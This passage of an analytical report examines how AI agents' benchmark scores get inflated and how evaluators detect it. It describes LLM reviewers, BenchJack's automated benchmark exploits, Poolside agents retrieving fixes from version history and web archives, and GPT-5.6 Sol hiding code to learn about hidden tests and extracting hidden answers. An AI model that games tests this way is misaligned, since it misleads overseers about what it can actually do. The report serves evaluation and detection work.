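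Each of CAISI's three reviewer models gave a score from 1 to 10 for its confidence that cheating had occurred, explained its reasons and listed the relevant messages. An average score of at least 5 counted as a detection. One very confident reviewer could therefore be enough, as with scores of 10, 3 and 2.

CAISI deliberately started with reviewers that flagged too much, such as any internet search, so that it would not overlook whole types of cheating. People then read the flagged transcripts and refined the instructions. Cases in which the reviewers disagreed helped to identify unclear rules. According to CAISI, several changes improved the reviews:

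- Information about the intended solution made the reviewers much more reliable, especially on hacking challenges, where the secret answer can be hidden in many legitimate ways.
- The reviewers had trouble inferring from the transcript whether an agent had solved the task, so CAISI gave them the score.
- Examples of both cheating and acceptable behaviour helped the reviewers to apply the rules.
- Clearer rules in the agents' own instructions reduced false alarms. One old prompt had banned looking up any additional information about a vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the affected program's source code.

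People checked every successful case that CAISI reported, so false alarms should be rare in the published figures. CAISI gives no miss rate, and estimating one would require people to read a sample of transcripts that the reviewers did not flag.

CAISI's agents had internet access, but CAISI found code lookup in only 2 of about 2,490 attempts on SWE-bench Verified. Cursor's auditor found it in 401 of 637 successes on SWE-bench Pro. Cursor tested a newer model, and Jain reports much more hacking by newer Claude models than by older ones. But the benchmarks, prompts and methods of review also differed, so the two figures don't measure a trend.

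CAISI suggests discarding attempts that broke the rules when they are rare, or automatically marking them as failures when they are common. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* describes a strict version that fails a successful attempt if the transcript contains certain commands for reading version history, even if the agent learned nothing useful from them. If Cursor had marked all 401 retrieved fixes as failures, Opus 4.8 Max would have scored about 32%. It scored 73.0% when rerun with those shortcuts closed. Marking attempts as failures enforces the rules, but a rerun gives a better estimate of what the agent can do.

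### Shortcuts that remain open

A strict harness closes only the shortcuts its designers know about. In the tests by Dan and colleagues, some agents that could not download a software package fabricated one outside their submitted patch. Their solutions passed in the agents' own workspaces but failed when the researchers applied the patches to a clean copy of the project. A strict rerun that scored the work in the original workspaces would have counted these solutions as honest successes.

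*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a benchmark's score an agent can get without doing the tasks. Their system, BenchJack, uses a coding agent to study how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, search for eight general kinds of weakness, and build a working exploit. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to an agent during a normal test.

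BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. It built an exploit for each benchmark and obtained near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. The reach of the flaws matters more than their number, because many affected only one task or were not exploitable alone, while a single weakness in the scoring system could give an agent credit for almost every task. The most serious problems often arose because the agent and the scoring program shared an environment, or because the scoring program relied on results that the agent could alter.

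A near-perfect exploit score shows what a determined attacker could get, but it doesn't measure how often agents cheat in normal use. BenchJack was designed to find exploits, whereas an ordinary agent is asked to do the task. BenchJack's near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified is therefore compatible with the low cheating rates CAISI found there. But BenchJack's results do mean that a very high score alone doesn't prove ability.

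Wang and his co-workers also tested whether repairs would prevent further exploits. A coding agent patched each benchmark against the exploit that BenchJack had found, and almost all the original exploits stopped working. BenchJack then searched the repaired benchmarks again. Only four of the repairs reduced the share of exploitable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

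The four benchmarks with better initial designs went through three rounds of attack and repair. The share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four. It reached zero on OSWorld (desktop-computer tasks) and WebArena (website tasks), meaning that BenchJack found no further exploits. Claude Code powered both the attacks and the repairs, so a different attacker might find weaknesses that it missed.

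## Reported jumps and what explained them

When a model suddenly scores much higher, its developer has to decide which checks to run before anyone knows the cause. Five well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 had quite different causes, and in two of them nobody has reported cheating.

### A weekend leap at Poolside

While Poolside, which develops coding models, was training Laguna M.1 by reinforcement learning, one run's score on SWE-bench Pro "leapt 20%" over a weekend, to about 64%. According to *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026), that score would have put Laguna first on the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models.

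It is unclear whether the 20% gain is in percentage points or relative to the earlier score. If it is in percentage points, the score rose from about 44%. If it is relative, the score rose from about 53%, a gain of 11 points. Even the smaller gain is about four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The team suspected reward hacking because the model had not made a similar gain on other benchmarks. They easily traced the gain to the task files, which still contained version history from after each bug report. The agent was searching that history for the fix. In one task from Ansible, a tool for managing servers, the agent searched the whole history for the term `ensure_type`, found a later change that dealt with the same problem, and displayed it in full.

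Poolside removed the later history, but further transcript review showed other routes to the answers. An agent working on a Django task tried to download the project from GitHub and search that copy. Blocking GitHub helped, but the harness needed the site to install software, and agents had legitimate reasons to read other projects' code there. Agents then tried web archives, the code-hosting site Bitbucket and package registries. In a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, the agent tried to download a released version to read the file it had to repair.

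Some cases were hard to classify. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 involves path tracing, a method of rendering images. The agent found a well-known small path tracer on its author's website and drew on it without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, because finding a similar solved problem is an important part of programming.

Telling the agent not to use online solutions or copy from the version history reduced the hacking but did not end it. Poolside is also building LLM judges, which worked well in early experiments but can catch only the kinds of hack their instructions describe, so the company still has people and review agents read samples of transcripts.

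The transcripts show that the agent looked up answers, but not how much of the gain came from doing so, because Adams and colleagues don't report the run's score after each fix. Poolside was lucky that the gain stood out. Adams and colleagues found the same fault in Multi-SWE-bench, another benchmark built from bug fixes. If the agent had exploited it on every benchmark the team was watching, the scores would have risen together.

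### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can distort a result even more when the score comes from a fitted curve, as METR's 50% time horizon does. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it is not how long the agent can keep running.

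To estimate the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR's method fits a curve of this form to the results:

share of tasks solved = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the share is 50%.

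METR (2026) detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR then calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
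|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first figure is too low if Sol could have solved some of those tasks honestly. The last counts tasks as solved when Sol didn't do the work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. It probably also biases the result upwards, because agents tend to cheat more when the honest work is hard, so the discarded attempts would include many that Sol would otherwise have failed. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

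The shape of the curve makes these differences larger. Suppose b is 0.6. A model that solves 50% of tasks lasting 11.3 hours has a horizon of 11.3 hours, and one that solves 87% of the same tasks has a horizon of about 270 hours. Changing the verdicts on a few long tasks can therefore multiply the horizon many times over. The longest tasks take a person about a day, so the set has none long enough to confirm a horizon of weeks.

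METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.

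A rerun with the loopholes closed, as in Cursor's harness comparison, would be more informative than any rule for scoring the old attempts. But someone has to find the loopholes first, and a benchmark's designers may not anticipate attacks like Sol's on the hidden tests.

### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores on one day

Two scores can differ greatly without any cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come with no instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the benchmark's makers published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for it on the same day.

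ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scores come from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. The gap between the two harnesses' scores appears at every level of reasoning effort.

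| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% with the two memory features switched on. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and its oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol kept having to work out the game again. OpenAI has an interest in favouring its own settings, but its products use these settings, and they give the model no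 information about the games beyond what it has already observed.

Contamination is a poor explanation for the gap, because anything Astra learned about the games in training would be available in both harnesses. But it could have raised both scores. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at max effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and an agent that already knew the solutions would also need few actions. ARC Prize's examples of Astra's notes are evidence against such prior knowledge, since they show Astra tracking objects and working out what each control does. However, the 99.9% run relied on hidden reasoning that ARC Prize can't read, so a transcript review has less to examine.

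The harness gap mainly distorted comparisons between models. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With both models in that harness, the difference falls from 92.1 points to 54.9, which is still very large. The other 37.2 points come from changing the harness. ARC Prize now plans to report both results with clear labels.

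### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems that mathematicians wrote for the benchmark and kept mostly unpublished. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and had also solved the last problem that no AI model had solved before. This comes from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

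The two scores come from different versions of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update in June 2026 that corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. Two of the remaining 43 are public and don't count towards the score, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 of 41 problems.

The corrections can explain only a little of the rise. Models had solved at most three problems by launch. At least 29 of the 48 problems then used for scoring were sound, so even if every faulty problem had been impossible, models had solved at most about 10% of the sound ones.

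More computation probably explains some of the rest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in November 2025 Epoch let models process up to ten times as much text, because they were increasingly reaching the previous limit. Nobody has published a comparison that separates the effect of this change from better mathematical ability.

The review may also have favoured the models slightly. According to 量子位, Epoch used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians then checked each one. A model is more likely to flag a problem when its answer differs from the official one than when it makes the same mistake. Errors that lowered the models' scores were therefore probably easier to find than errors that raised them.

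OpenAI's access to the benchmark is a more serious reason for doubt. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* states that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 scored problems and their solutions. Epoch held back the other 20. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight problems across two runs, five of them from the held-back set. It therefore solved 25% of the held-back problems and 11% of those OpenAI could see. Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern, though the numbers are small.

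Astra must have solved at least 12 problems that OpenAI had never received, unless Epoch had shared more of the held-back set in the meantime. Even if all seven removed problems came from that set, 13 remained, and Astra failed only one problem in total.

A competitor's results also support the gain. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's model scored 88% on the corrected problems in Epoch's tests. 量子位 gives 90.2%, a difference of one problem. Anthropic had no access to the problems, so access evidently isn't needed to score close to 90%.

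The mathematician Jay Pantone wrote the last problem to be solved. He said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own. This suggests that Astra did the intended mathematics, but a model that had seen Pantone's solution would also produce something close to it. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI had access to the problem.

Open problems avoid this difficulty because there are no solutions to leak. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. Models must submit a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Given one attempt and a $300 budget per problem, Astra solved two (3%) and four other models solved none.

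A difference of two problems is too small to establish that Astra is better than the other models. But the successes don't look like luck, because Epoch found that Astra solved one of the two problems in all six further attempts and the other in all four. These attempts were outside the benchmark's rules, and many had larger budgets. The proofs show ability at research mathematics, but they don't confirm the figure of 97.6%, since proving an open problem in Lean is much harder than finding an answer that someone already knows.

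OpenAI's list of results is weaker evidence because OpenAI chose what to publish. The blogger thezvi's post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying the company had also tried other major problems without success. thezvi also cautions that a valid Lean proof may not prove exactly what the announcement claims.

The gain carries over better to mathematics than to software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines results from many benchmarks. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The mathematics index probably includes FrontierMath, so it is only partly independent of the FrontierMath result.

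A model can also do better on FrontierMath by finding useful work by other people, which the rules allow. *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026) quotes a preliminary analysis by Epoch, in which GPT-5.4 Pro seemed to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work on one problem. Epoch allows models to look up papers because the problems are unpublished. The same behaviour on a coding benchmark might count as answer lookup.

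Astra's record on ExploitBench, a benchmark of attacks on software, has less support. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 100%, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a consultancy's blog, reports that the score falls to 39% on a version without historical vulnerabilities. Astra may have memorized published attacks, but the tasks in that version may also be harder.

### Flagging departures from past trends

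A large gain over a year may still be in line with earlier progress. An auditor can fit a trend to past scores, extend it to the date of the new score and measure how far that score is from the trend. The null hypothesis is that the earlier trend continues. METR made an informal comparison of this kind for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and described its estimated horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes as "on-trend".

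The expected score on FrontierMath depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. By late January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had raised it to 31% by solving 15 of 48 problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. A straight line through these two points reaches 61% in early September 2026.

But a straight line eventually passes 100%, so forecasters often use log-odds instead:

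log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

Here p is the score as a fraction. The log-odds rose from −2.94 to −0.79 in about six and a half months. At that rate, they would reach 1.67 in early September, or a score of 84%.

Both forecasts are very uncertain because there are so few problems. The 95% range is roughly 32% to 90% for the straight line and 43% to 97% for the log-odds trend. If we also account for luck in Astra's own run, the probability of a score of at least 97.6% is about 1% under the straight line and 10% under the log-odds trend. An auditor using a 5% threshold would therefore flag Astra under the straight line but clear it under the log-odds trend.

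The size of the jump also depends on which earlier score it is compared with. Claude Fable 5 had solved 36 or 37 of the 41 corrected problems in June, so Astra's 40 was only three or four more. Most of the rise had already happened, across models from several companies.

The contrast is even sharper on ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7% in the Standard harness. Astra would have scored about 15% if each release added the same number of points, and 64% if each multiplied the odds of success by the same factor. The second figure is very close to Astra's actual score, but that may be a coincidence, and two earlier scores are far too few to tell which trend is right.

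A trend test will also flag real breakthroughs, which depart from the trend by definition. If evaluators mark down any result that is too far above the trend, they may discount the progress they most need to notice. METR's conclusion about Sol carries some of this risk, although METR also had other benchmark scores as evidence.

A test is just as likely to miss hacking that raises scores gradually. If agents have been finding a few more answers online with each release, those gains are already part of the trend, and a new inflated score will look normal. SWE-bench Verified had serious problems, but its best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. This was slower than earlier progress, so a test for unusually fast gains would have flagged nothing.

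### The SWE-bench Verified audit

In its February 2026 study, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, choosing those that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and accepted only certain ways of writing a correct fix. For example, one task from the code checker Pylint is to add support for type hints, but its tests load a function called `get_annotation` that isn't in the task description. A correct patch that uses any other name fails. In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide. The description of one task from SymPy, an algebra library, covers a single bug in a function, while the tests also cover two others. The remaining 7 tasks had other faults.

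The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, where faults are more likely. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of them were solvable from the description, an agent with no exposure to the answers could score at most 83.6%, only slightly above the record at the time.

Exposure to the answers helps most on these tasks. An agent that remembers the official Pylint fix knows to name its function `get_annotation`, while an equally skilled agent that hasn't seen the fix probably fails. Faulty tests therefore lower the scores of models that haven't seen the answers and widen the advantage of models that have. If exposure explained all 31 of GPT-5.2's successes on nearly impossible tasks, it would account for 6.2 points of the model's score, about as much as the record had risen in six months.

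OpenAI looked for memorised answers by having GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task, changing its approach as it went. An LLM judge rated how much specific information each model revealed. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment verbatim from the original code when given one task's number and a short description of the change. GPT-5.2 reproduced the official fix for another task from a fragment of the bug report.

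This method could raise false alarms because GPT-5 could see the official fix and might reveal parts of it. OpenAI used a second judge to check for such hints and reviewed the strongest examples by hand. It also tried the method on SWE-bench Pro, where signs of contamination were rarer and no model reproduced a complete fix. This makes it less likely that the questioning itself produced the results on SWE-bench Verified.

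OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software development. It has strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks and that many tests were faulty. The evidence doesn't show how much of any particular gain was false, because OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks with strong contamination or a score corrected for it. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit found many broken tasks in that benchmark too.

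### What each check would have flagged

The table shows how the main checks apply to the five cases. "Flagged" means investigators used the check and it gave them a reason for suspicion. "Likely" and "unlikely" are estimates of whether a check would have flagged the result.

| Check | Laguna M.1 on SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores | FrontierMath Tier 4 | SWE-bench Verified |
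|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size compared with chance | Likely | Unclear | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Departure from past trends | Likely | Flagged (270 hours) | Depends on the curve | Depends on the curve | Unlikely |
| Comparison with similar tasks | Flagged | Flagged (270 hours) | Unclear | Unlikely | Unclear |
| Memorisation tests | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely to explain the gap | Unclear | Flagged |
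| Hidden tests | Unlikely | Unclear | Not applicable | Not applicable | Unlikely |
| Other measures of quality | Unlikely | Unclear | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unclear |
| Reruns with shortcuts closed | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Unclear | Unlikely |
| Reading transcripts | Flagged | Flagged | Unlikely | Unlikely | Flagged |

The test against chance would flag the ARC-AGI-3 gap and the rise on FrontierMath as readily as Laguna's jump. Hidden tests would probably have missed Laguna's copied fixes, and GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the hidden tests themselves.

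Several of the table's entries would change if the question were different. For example, reading transcripts is unlikely to reveal cheating in Astra's games, but it helps explain why the two harnesses give different scores. The table also omits the check that found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. Engineers had to read the tasks, because comparing agents' scores could not show which correct patches the tests were rejecting.

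### Why published cases give no error rates

Counting the correct flags in these cases would not give a valid success rate, because people usually write about a suspicious score when they have found something interesting. Undetected hacks can't appear in such a collection, and developers who investigate a high score and find nothing wrong have little reason to publish.

Suppose auditors examine 100 gains, of which 20 involve hacking. Their check flags 15 of the 20 hacked gains and 16 of the 80 legitimate ones, so its miss rate is 25%, its false-alarm rate is 20%, and 48% of its flags are right. The auditors publish 12 of the 15 hacks they found and only one of the 16 false alarms. In those 13 published cases, the check appears to be right 92% of the time and to miss no hacks.

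Commercial interests also affect which cases become public. Poolside described hacking that it had caught internally in a training run, which reflects well on its monitoring. A company that found the same problem in a product it had already advertised would have more to lose by disclosing it. Cases also reach the public more easily when the benchmark belongs to an outside organisation that publishes its methods, as ARC Prize and Epoch do.

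Auditors could avoid much of this bias by choosing cases before they know the outcomes. For example, they might examine every reported gain of more than 10 points over a year and publish each result, including the false alarms. To estimate the miss rate, they would also need to investigate a random sample of the gains that passed every check.
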